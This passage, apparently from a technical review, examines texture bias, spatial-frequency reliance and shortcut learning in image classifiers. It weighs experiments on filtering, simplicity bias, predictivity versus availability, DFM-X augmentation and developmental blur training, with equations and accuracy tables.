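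The control also helps test whether the network had become used to straight artificial borders, since modern training often pastes rectangles from one picture into another. On the 8 by 8 grid, the network handled the lines hardly better than the standard network did, but its score on shuffled images rose from 7 to 34 percent, so most of that improvement must have another cause.

### What smoothing implies for high frequencies

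The 80 percent score would be strong evidence against heavy reliance on high frequencies if texture were the same as high-frequency detail. Burgert and colleagues' definition of texture suggests this equivalence because it includes high-frequency local variation. They also checked their filters partly by measuring high-frequency energy, the share of an image's energy beyond a radius of 11 cycles. That radius is only about a tenth of the highest frequency a 224-pixel image can represent along each axis, so stripes that repeat every 16 pixels would count as high-frequency.

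The bilateral filter left about 49 percent of this high-frequency energy in place. Much of it was probably at strong edges, which the filter preserves and which contain the highest frequencies an image can hold. The network therefore kept 80 percent of its accuracy on images that still had plenty of high-frequency information. The result shows that the network can tolerate smoother surfaces, but not that it can work without fine detail.

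Gaussian blur, their alternative filter, removes frequencies more evenly and left 31 percent of the energy. With a standard deviation of 2 pixels, it keeps about 73 percent of the amplitude of the 14-cycle stripe wave and 6 percent of the 42-cycle harmonic, so a zebra would still have stripes, but softer ones. This blur therefore suppresses both fine textures and sharp contours while sparing coarse textures. Lin and colleagues' low-pass tests on large photographs are more direct evidence about high frequencies. In those tests, a ResNet-50 lost little accuracy until the cutoff fell below 64 cycles.

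The finding on local shape may even favour the high-frequency account. Contours within a 37-pixel region are small, and sharp ones have energy extending to the highest frequencies. A network that recognises a dog by the outline of its ear could depend more on high frequencies than one that recognises a zebra by broad stripes. Rejecting texture bias therefore does not refute premise 2.

The shuffling test has the reverse problem. The new edges add high-frequency energy to the image, but Burgert and colleagues' measure can't register the increase because it caps the ratio of the new value to the old one at 1. Their score of 1.000 for shuffled images means that high-frequency energy did not fall on average. It could have risen considerably, and a network sensitive to high frequencies might have failed for that reason.

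### The case that convolution is responsible

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues the opposite, that texture bias comes from feed-forward convolution, in which signals pass through the layers without feedback from later ones, and that more data or augmentation will not remove it. Kayyam argues that local patterns are easier to detect than long-range structure because each filter covers only a small region. Pooling then discards the exact positions of those patterns, which define a global shape. On this view, augmentation can change a network's answers without changing this mechanism, and the bias returns when conditions change.

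Kayyam's ICML paper, *Position*, argues that much of the earlier disagreement comes from confusing sensitivity to local contours with an understanding of global shape. This is compatible with Burgert and colleagues' finding that a standard CNN depends far more on local contours than on the overall arrangement. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) measured sensitivity to the arrangement of parts without involving texture, and found it low to modest in 92 networks. These included transformers, so the weakness isn't specific to convolution.

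Kayyam also criticises both methods, because cue conflict puts texture in the background and suppression doesn't fully remove either cue. To avoid these problems, Kayyam trained small networks on 28-pixel images that showed either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, at random sizes and positions. Either cue was enough to solve the task. The test images swapped the textures, removed the shape or removed the texture. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the cues agreed and collapsed when they conflicted, because the networks followed the texture. The networks also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict and removal tests agreed.

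The experiment is clean, but it doesn't show that convolution causes the preference for texture. Texture alone beat shape alone in all four types of network that Kayyam tested, including a vision transformer and a fully connected network. The fully connected network has no local filters or pooling, so the stimuli must be able to produce the preference without them, probably because texture was the stronger cue. A circle covers 79 percent of a square of the same width, so if the two objects were equally wide, their shapes differed in about a fifth of the square's area, while their textures differed throughout. The preference also appeared on textured versions of MNIST and of FashionMNIST, a similar set of small clothing pictures.

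Kayyam made a CNN follow shape more often on the squares and circles by forcing most of its units to stay inactive, without changing the data. The improvement didn't carry over to MNIST or FashionMNIST, and Kayyam presents it only as a proof of principle. Hermann and colleagues found little effect when they replaced the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention (a shape bias of 20.2 percent, against 23.2 for the original). However, that attention covered only a small neighbourhood, so the experiment is a poor test of whether combining information across the whole image would help.

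Data and training can change what a single architecture relies on. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22 to 81 percent with training on stylized images, and its accuracy on images without local shape more than doubled with modern training. Kayyam's claim that the underlying mechanism stays the same is harder to test, because it is compatible with any behaviour on familiar images. It most clearly predicts that networks trained in these ways will return to following texture under new conditions, but the small experiment did not examine augmented networks.

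### Whether frequency shortcuts cause texture bias

In their 2025 study, Shunxin Wang and colleagues in the Twente group call frequency shortcut learning "an explicit cause of the texture-bias of ImageNet models". Their main evidence is that classes with shortcuts did worse than other classes on cartoons and paintings, which lack the original textures. We would expect this if the network recognises these classes by texture, but it doesn't show that learning a set of frequencies made the network prefer texture. The study also did not measure shape bias in networks with and without shortcuts.

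Frequency reliance and texture bias may be the same thing. A network that recognises zebras by their stripes also recognises them by the frequencies that make up the stripes. Saying that a shortcut makes it use those frequencies, and that the frequencies make it use texture, describes one behaviour twice. The frequencies could be a cause only if they could be changed without changing the texture, or the reverse. The group's own finding that different sets of frequencies can produce similar-looking textures suggests that texture is the more basic of the two.

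In the 2023 study, Wang and colleagues conclude that frequency shortcuts can consist of textures, shapes or colours, depending on what makes the classes easiest to separate. Training on stylized images greatly increases shape bias, yet the network they trained on such images had a strong frequency shortcut for Siamese cats. A network can therefore lose much of its texture bias and still have frequency shortcuts.

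Comparisons between architectures also give some evidence against the claim that shortcuts cause texture bias. The group found shortcuts in more classes for a vision transformer than for a ResNet-50. If shortcuts caused texture bias, the transformer should depend more on texture. Yet the vision transformer that Burgert and colleagues tested kept 92 percent of its accuracy when they suppressed texture, more than either of their ResNet-50s. The two groups may have used differently trained versions of these networks, so this evidence is only suggestive.

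Frequency use and shape bias are statistically linked. In the noise-masking experiments by Subramanian and colleagues, the position and width of a network's frequency channel, together with its sensitivity to noise, explained 51 percent of the variation in shape bias between networks. Augmentation could produce this link, since blur and noise change both frequency use and shape bias. A direct test would be to train several copies of one network, each prevented from using a different set of class-specific frequencies, and then measure their shape bias on images with the background texture masked out.

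## When frequency reliance counts as a spurious correlation, and whether changing it improves generalization

The Twente group treats a network's reliance on a zebra's stripes as a shortcut. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022), a paper on giving networks hints about which part of an input matters, describes a parent who teaches a child to recognise zebras by pointing to the animal and its stripes. In that example, the stripes are the right thing to learn. The disagreement comes partly from the word "shortcut", which researchers use for four different properties.

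### Four properties behind one word

A feature can be hard for people to see, easy for a network to learn, fragile (a small change to the image can erase it), or invalid outside the dataset (it no longer predicts the label there). Only the last property makes its correlation with the label spurious. Three features from earlier experiments compare as follows.

| Property | Fur texture | Camera trace | Zebra's stripes |
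|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for people to see | Only if the hairs are very fine | Usually | No |
| Easy for a network to learn | Yes | Yes, if it goes with the class | Yes |
| Fragile | Where the hairs are faint | Often, since recompression can overwrite it | No |
| Invalid outside the dataset | In drawings and on hairless animals | When the cameras change | Rarely |

Fur is a good cue for identifying animals in photographs, but it fails on a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's, an example from *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023). A trace left by the camera helps predict the class as long as every class keeps its usual cameras, but it becomes useless or misleading once a hospital buys a new scanner. Stripes are a reliable cue for zebras except in unusual cases, such as a person in zebra-patterned clothes.

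A high-frequency feature can have any of these properties without the other three:

- An intricate weave that distinguishes two fabrics may be too fine to see on a small screen. It can still have strong contrast, hold for every sample of the fabric and take a network a long time to learn.
- Narrow, high-contrast stripes are easy to learn, and they are also visible, sturdy and valid.
- A cat's whiskers are faint lines that a small perturbation could cover. People can see them in a close-up, cats have them everywhere, and their faintness makes them slow to learn.
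- The source tag on the Pascal VOC horse pictures is invalid elsewhere. Its small print is legible and hard to erase, and the deep network that Lapuschkin and colleagues tested hardly used it.

The Twente results show that whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the property used to define one. In 2025, Wang and colleagues found that shortcut classes had better accuracy under FGSM attacks, and inferred that the shortcut features themselves withstand adversarial noise. If a shortcut is defined as a fragile feature, these features are not shortcuts.

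In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li and colleagues try to combine the properties. They require a shortcut to be easy to learn and misleading, and they define it by comparing two features, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Let $\Omega_\alpha$ be the set of image pairs that differ in $\alpha$ but agree in $\beta$, and let $\delta$ be 1 when two values are equal and 0 otherwise. For a network $f$ and correct labels $Y$,

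$$S_\alpha=\mathbb E\big[\delta_{f(X_i),f(X_j)}-\delta_{Y(X_i),Y(X_j)}\ \big|\ (X_i,X_j)\in\Omega_\alpha\big].$$

A low $S_\alpha$ means the network separates images with the same label because they differ in $\alpha$. If $S_\alpha<S_\beta$, then $\alpha$ is a shortcut relative to $\beta$, and the shortcut bias is $(S_\beta-S_\alpha)/2$.

This definition makes shortcuts depend on the network as well as the data, which seems right, but it is very broad. Li and colleagues prove that if some feature determines the label perfectly, every network that makes mistakes has a shortcut relative to that feature. If such a network classifies some images of each class correctly, and $\alpha$ is its own answer and $\beta$ is the correct label, then $S_\alpha=-1$ and $S_\beta=1$, so the bias has its maximum value of 1. The formula doesn't account for how easy a feature is to learn, and the researchers add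 that condition later by restricting their analysis to features that emerge early in training.

### Simplicity bias

One theory is that networks pick up spurious features because they prefer simple ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that feature. In one of their artificial datasets, each example consists of 50 numbers, any one of which is enough to determine the class. One number is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separates them. Each of the other 49 is a "5-slab", in which the two classes alternate over five separate ranges, so a classifier needs four pieces.

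Networks trained on these data used only the simple number. When the researchers shuffled it among the examples, performance fell to chance, and when they shuffled the other 49 numbers, nothing changed. The same happened with images that had a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, always 0 with a car and 1 with a truck. Four CNNs, including ResNet-50, ignored the photograph completely, although GoogLeNet could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy from the photographs alone.

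This preference persisted even when it lowered the networks' accuracy. In another dataset, a network could reach at most 95 percent accuracy using the simple number, but 100 percent using any one of the complex numbers. Fully connected networks still relied on the simple number and scored about 95 percent, though they reached 100 percent after the researchers removed it. Adversarial training and averaging the outputs of several networks did not solve the problem.

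Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such demonstrations use partly artificial images because researchers lack a general definition of a feature. They provide one for networks with a single hidden layer. Natural photographs don't usually contain both a simple cue and a complex cue that predict the label perfectly, so the complete neglect of the complex cue in these experiments is probably an extreme case.

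Simplicity in this sense has no fixed relation to spatial frequency. Suppose fine stripes appear in every image of one class and in none of the other. If the stripes always fall in the same place, the coefficient of the matching wave is positive for the striped class and zero for the plain one, so one threshold separates the classes. If the stripes are shifted by half a cycle in some images, the coefficient is negative in those images. The plain class then lies between two groups of striped images, an arrangement called a 3-slab. Shah and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a network with one hidden layer learns a linear feature and makes almost no use of a 3-slab.

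By this measure, a compression trace aligned with the pixel grid is simpler than an animal's striped coat whose position varies between images, even if both have the same frequency. The difference is smaller for a CNN, because a filter followed by a nonlinearity and an average over positions can detect stripes anywhere in the image. The simplicity of a feature therefore depends partly on the architecture.

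### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and their co-authors separate two properties that Shah and colleagues vary together in some experiments. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. Hermann and colleagues generate data from a shortcut feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$:

$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c,\qquad \rho_i=\Pr\big(y=\operatorname{sign}(z_i)\big).$$

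Both $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random unit vectors. Each feature's predictivity is $\rho_i$, and its amplification $\alpha_i$ controls its availability by making it stronger in the input. The researchers compare each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier and call any extra reliance on $z_s$ shortcut bias. The comparison matters because using a partly reliable cue is often the best strategy.

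When both features were 90 percent predictive, an eight-layer network preferred the more strongly amplified one. With 64 times the amplification, it was biased towards this shortcut even when the shortcut was only 85 percent predictive. The bias grew with depth and was small in linear networks. In an image version, the colours of a circle and a square carried the two features, and ResNet-18 was biased towards the circle when it covered four times as many pixels, even if its colour was less predictive.

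Their theory covers wide two-layer networks and relies on several approximations. For networks with the usual nonlinearity, it predicts greater sensitivity to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

$$a_1^2\mu_1^2>a_2^2\mu_2^2.$$

Here $a_i$ is the amplification and $\mu_i$ is the distance of each class average from zero. This distance increases with the predictivity $\rho_i$ according to $\rho_i=\Phi(\mu_i)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

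In a photograph, the rule puts high-frequency waves at a severe disadvantage. A 16-cycle wave is typically an eighth as strong as a 2-cycle wave, so it needs eight times the $\mu$ to compete. If the 2-cycle wave predicts the label 55 percent of the time, the 16-cycle wave must predict it about 84 percent of the time. This fits the evidence that networks learn coarse layout first. The disadvantage in CNNs is probably smaller, since Caro and colleagues found that narrow, shared filters pick up faint detail unusually well. The theory gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

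Hermann and colleagues also tested ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The more closely the background matched the bird type in training, the worse the network did on birds in the wrong setting, and the effect was much larger than for an optimal classifier. To change availability, they altered only the backgrounds. Low-pass filtering made the networks rely more on the bird, so fine detail had helped make the background a shortcut. Removing patches or colour and adding noise had similar effects, so high frequencies were one source of availability among several. Strong blurring may also erase the difference between a forest and a lake, which would remove information about the setting rather than just make it harder to extract.

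Other measurements also fail to cleanly separate a shortcut's availability from its correlation with the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that measured availability rises with this correlation. It also notes that when several shortcuts affect a label, the measure can miss those a network learns later.

### What a frequency description adds and misses

Researchers know the shortcut in Waterbirds because it was deliberately built into the dataset. The Twente search needs only a trained network and images with class labels, so it can find cues that nobody has thought to label, such as a texture or a compression pattern. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, by contrast, requires knowing the right cue in advance. Because the Twente search doesn't use such knowledge, its dominant frequency maps don't show whether a cue is valid, and the same coefficients could represent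 a zebra's coat or a camera's sharpening filter.

Many shortcuts can't be usefully described in terms of frequency. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) studies three: a small handwritten digit in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, the backgrounds in Waterbirds, and a correlation between gender and hair colour in celebrity photographs. The digit's strokes spread over many frequencies, and a mask that keeps or removes whole Fourier coefficients can't select a corner of the image. A bird and the lake behind it share most of their frequencies. Hair colour affects the low frequencies, but no set of coefficients represents gender.

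They also measured how much each part of a network contributed to the errors, by training some parts on images with the shortcut and the rest on clean images. No single block of layers accounted for the errors. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and later layers mostly by losing features that would have worked on clean images. A repair confined to the first layer, such as smoothing its filters, would therefore probably leave much of this kind of shortcut in place.

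### Frequency measures in 48 networks

If reliance on high frequencies is a general cause of poor generalization, networks that rely on them less should generalize better. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper tested this with 48 networks. All were ResNet-50s trained without extra data, so they differed only in how they were trained. Fifteen came from a series on adversarial training, and the others used augmentations, stylized images, training without labels or modern training recipes.

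The researchers measured low-frequency bias by keeping only the lowest 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of each frequency axis, averaging accuracy across the four ranges, and dividing by accuracy on unfiltered images. They measured high-frequency bias the same way, but removed those ranges instead. They used the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues to measure texture bias. To measure the critical band, they repeated the noise-masking test of Subramanian and colleagues on all 50,000 validation images and adjusted for networks that handle low contrast badly.

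They sorted the generalization tests into four groups. The first contains ordinary photographs. The second contains two sets of artificial corruptions and one set of naturally difficult photographs. The third contains new styles, including renditions, sketches and stylized images. The fourth contains weak PGD attacks of half a grey level. The table gives rank correlations over all 48 networks, with a dash where the result was not statistically significant.

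| Measure | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted or difficult images | New styles | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | −0.76 | −0.53 | – | 0.47 |
| Low-frequency bias | – | – | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| High-frequency bias | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| Width of critical band | −0.72 | −0.76 | −0.31 | 0.49 |

High-frequency bias correlated with better results on everything except adversarial attacks, which is nearly the reverse of what premise 5 would suggest. Even that exception depends on including the adversarially trained networks, which hardly use high frequencies and resist attacks well. Among the 33 networks outside the adversarial series, high-frequency bias correlated positively with resistance to attacks, at 0.53.

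These correlations are weaker evidence for the benefits of high frequencies than they seem. In 42 of the 48 networks, the high-frequency score was 0.02 or less, so the ranking mostly reflects tiny differences. Networks that tolerate unusual images will tend to do well on filtered and corrupted ones, whatever frequencies they normally use. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that the correlations may come from frequency shortcuts shared by the datasets, though they consider this unlikely across such varied tests. They conclude that none of the biases explains generalization on its own.

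Their results for individual networks show that the two frequency scores determine little. DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through altered image-processing networks, and PixMix blends them with fractals and other patterns. The frequency scores are ratios, and the remaining columns give percent accuracy.

| Training | Low-frequency score | High-frequency score | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Renditions | Sketches |
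|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.63 | 0.01 | 76.2 | 41.1 | 36.2 | 24.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.84 | 0.09 | 75.8 | 59.5 | 46.8 | 32.6 |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 0.68 | 0.03 | 78.1 | 53.0 | 40.3 | 29.2 |
| Stylized images only | 0.56 | 0.04 | 60.2 | 39.8 | 40.2 | 30.1 |
| Adversarial, 8 grey levels | 0.78 | 0.00 | 54.5 | 28.8 | 34.8 | 18.6 |
| Modern recipe (torchvision) | 0.66 | 0.01 | 80.3 | 50.0 | 41.6 | 28.4 |

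Adversarial training shifted the network strongly towards low frequencies and made it worse on corruptions, renditions and sketches. DeepAugment with AugMix raised both frequency scores and improved performance on all three, so it seems to have widened the range of frequencies the network can use instead of shifting it. The modern recipe improved performance by 4 to 9 points with almost no change in either score.

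Accuracy gains on corrupted images don't always come with similar gains on new styles, or vice versa. PixMix added 12 points on ImageNet-C but only 4 on renditions. Training on stylized images alone slightly lowered accuracy on corruptions but raised it by 4 points on renditions and 6 on sketches. A method that has been tested only on corruptions, even successfully, may therefore do little to improve accuracy on drawings or on images from new cameras or hospitals.

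### Training with the frequencies of other classes

Comparing finished networks can't show what would happen if someone changed a network's frequency use and nothing else. *DFM-X*, the Twente group's augmentation method, comes closer by targeting frequency shortcuts directly. Wang and colleagues first compute a dominant frequency map for every CIFAR-10 class in an ordinary ResNet-18. When training a new network, they filter a share of the images from class $i$ through the map of another class $k$:

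$$\hat x^{\,i}=\mathcal F^{-1}\big[\mathcal F[x^i]\odot \mathrm{DFM}^k\big],\qquad i\ne k.$$

A truck image might keep only the frequencies that had identified frogs but still be labeled "truck", so those frequencies should no longer reliably indicate a frog. The table gives percent accuracy on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The method altered 50 percent of the training images for ResNet-18 and 30 percent for ResNet-34.

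| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, corrupted | ResNet-34, clean | ResNet-34, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 | 77.5 | 93.0 | 79.8 |
| DFM-X | 92.1 | 81.4 | 93.8 | 82.3 |
| AugMix | 93.4 | 83.5 | 92.2 | 83.7 |
| AugMix and DFM-X | 92.0 | 84.6 | 93.5 | 86.4 |
| AutoAugment | 93.5 | 82.8 | 94.1 | 83.7 |
| AutoAugment and DFM-X | 92.7 | 84.4 | 93.7 | 85.7 |

DFM-X alone improved accuracy on corrupted images by 2 to 4 points, less than AugMix or AutoAugment did. Combining it with either method usually raised accuracy a little further. Wang and colleagues think AugMix and AutoAugment did better partly because they resemble the test corruptions. For ResNet-18, DFM-X reduced errors most under noise and least under blur. It also raised accuracy under PGD attacks of 4 grey levels from 38.4 to 45.9 percent, and under attacks of 8 levels from 10.0 to 14.2 percent. The attack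 was probably not very strong, since an ordinary network scored only 0.3 percent when Haohan Wang's team attacked it at about the same limit.

These gains may not have come from removing shortcuts. Like the group's other studies, this one has no control with other masks, and heavy filtering of any kind might make a network more tolerant of damaged images. The study also doesn't check whether the new networks had fewer frequency shortcuts. The researchers computed the maps from test images, so some information about the test set entered training, though ten masks can't reveal much.

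The group's 2025 results make the explanation harder to accept. If shortcuts help on corrupted images and under attack, removing them should lower accuracy on those tests, but DFM-X raised it. Either DFM-X works mainly as general-purpose augmentation, or the shortcut classes did well only because they were easy. Images in new styles would be a better test, but the DFM-X experiments cover only corruptions and attacks.

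### Training on blurred and low-contrast images

Blurring the training images is a more direct way to reduce reliance on fine detail. According to *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016), brief further training on blurred images greatly improved accuracy on blurred images, and much of the original failure came from training only on sharp ones. This gain is useful, but the test images had the same defect as the new training images.

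A more ambitious idea is to imitate infant vision by training on blurred images first and sharp ones later. *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* (2019) compares a network trained on blurred images for 250 epochs and then on a mixture of blurred and sharp images for 500 with a network trained only on the mixture for 500 epochs. The second network did better, apparently because the early training on blurred images had left the first with a worse starting point.

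Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, had more success with a gradual version. Their images became sharper, more colourful and richer in faint detail during training, following measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. They simulated the growth of contrast sensitivity with a threshold on the images' Fourier components that suppressed weak components at first and let more through over time.

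Training ResNet-50 with only the blur from this programme raised its shape bias only from 0.34 to 0.41, and blur with reduced colour raised it to 0.44. The contrast threshold alone raised it to 0.73, and all three together raised it to 0.85. Shuffling the stages in time produced fewer shape-based answers.

The effect on accuracy depended on the settings. On ecoset, a set of 1.5 million photographs, one version raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy from 63.0 to 65.0 percent. Another reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. The researchers also tested networks on scenes whose parts form a larger abstract shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the shape in 8.7 percent of these images, compared with 14.3 percent for one trained on stylized images and 36.2 percent for the most shape-biased version of the new method. This is a gain in a new setting, unlike a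 gain on blurred photographs after training on blurred photographs.

The contrast threshold removes weak components, whatever their frequency. In photographs these are mostly fine detail, since high frequencies are usually weak, but the threshold can keep the strong high-frequency components that make contours sharp. Blur removes both weak and strong high-frequency components. The large difference between the two methods suggests that, at least for shape bias, a component's strength matters more than its frequency.

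Making a network rely less on fine detail can also strengthen a different shortcut. Li and colleagues trained networks to tell whether coloured handwritten digits were below 5, in a dataset where colour was a misleading shortcut. The networks learned colour first and the digits later. Adding random noise to the images increased the shortcut bias, although the noise carried no information about the class. Noise obscures thin strokes more than it obscures a digit's overall colour, so it probably pushed the networks towards colour, the low-frequency cue.
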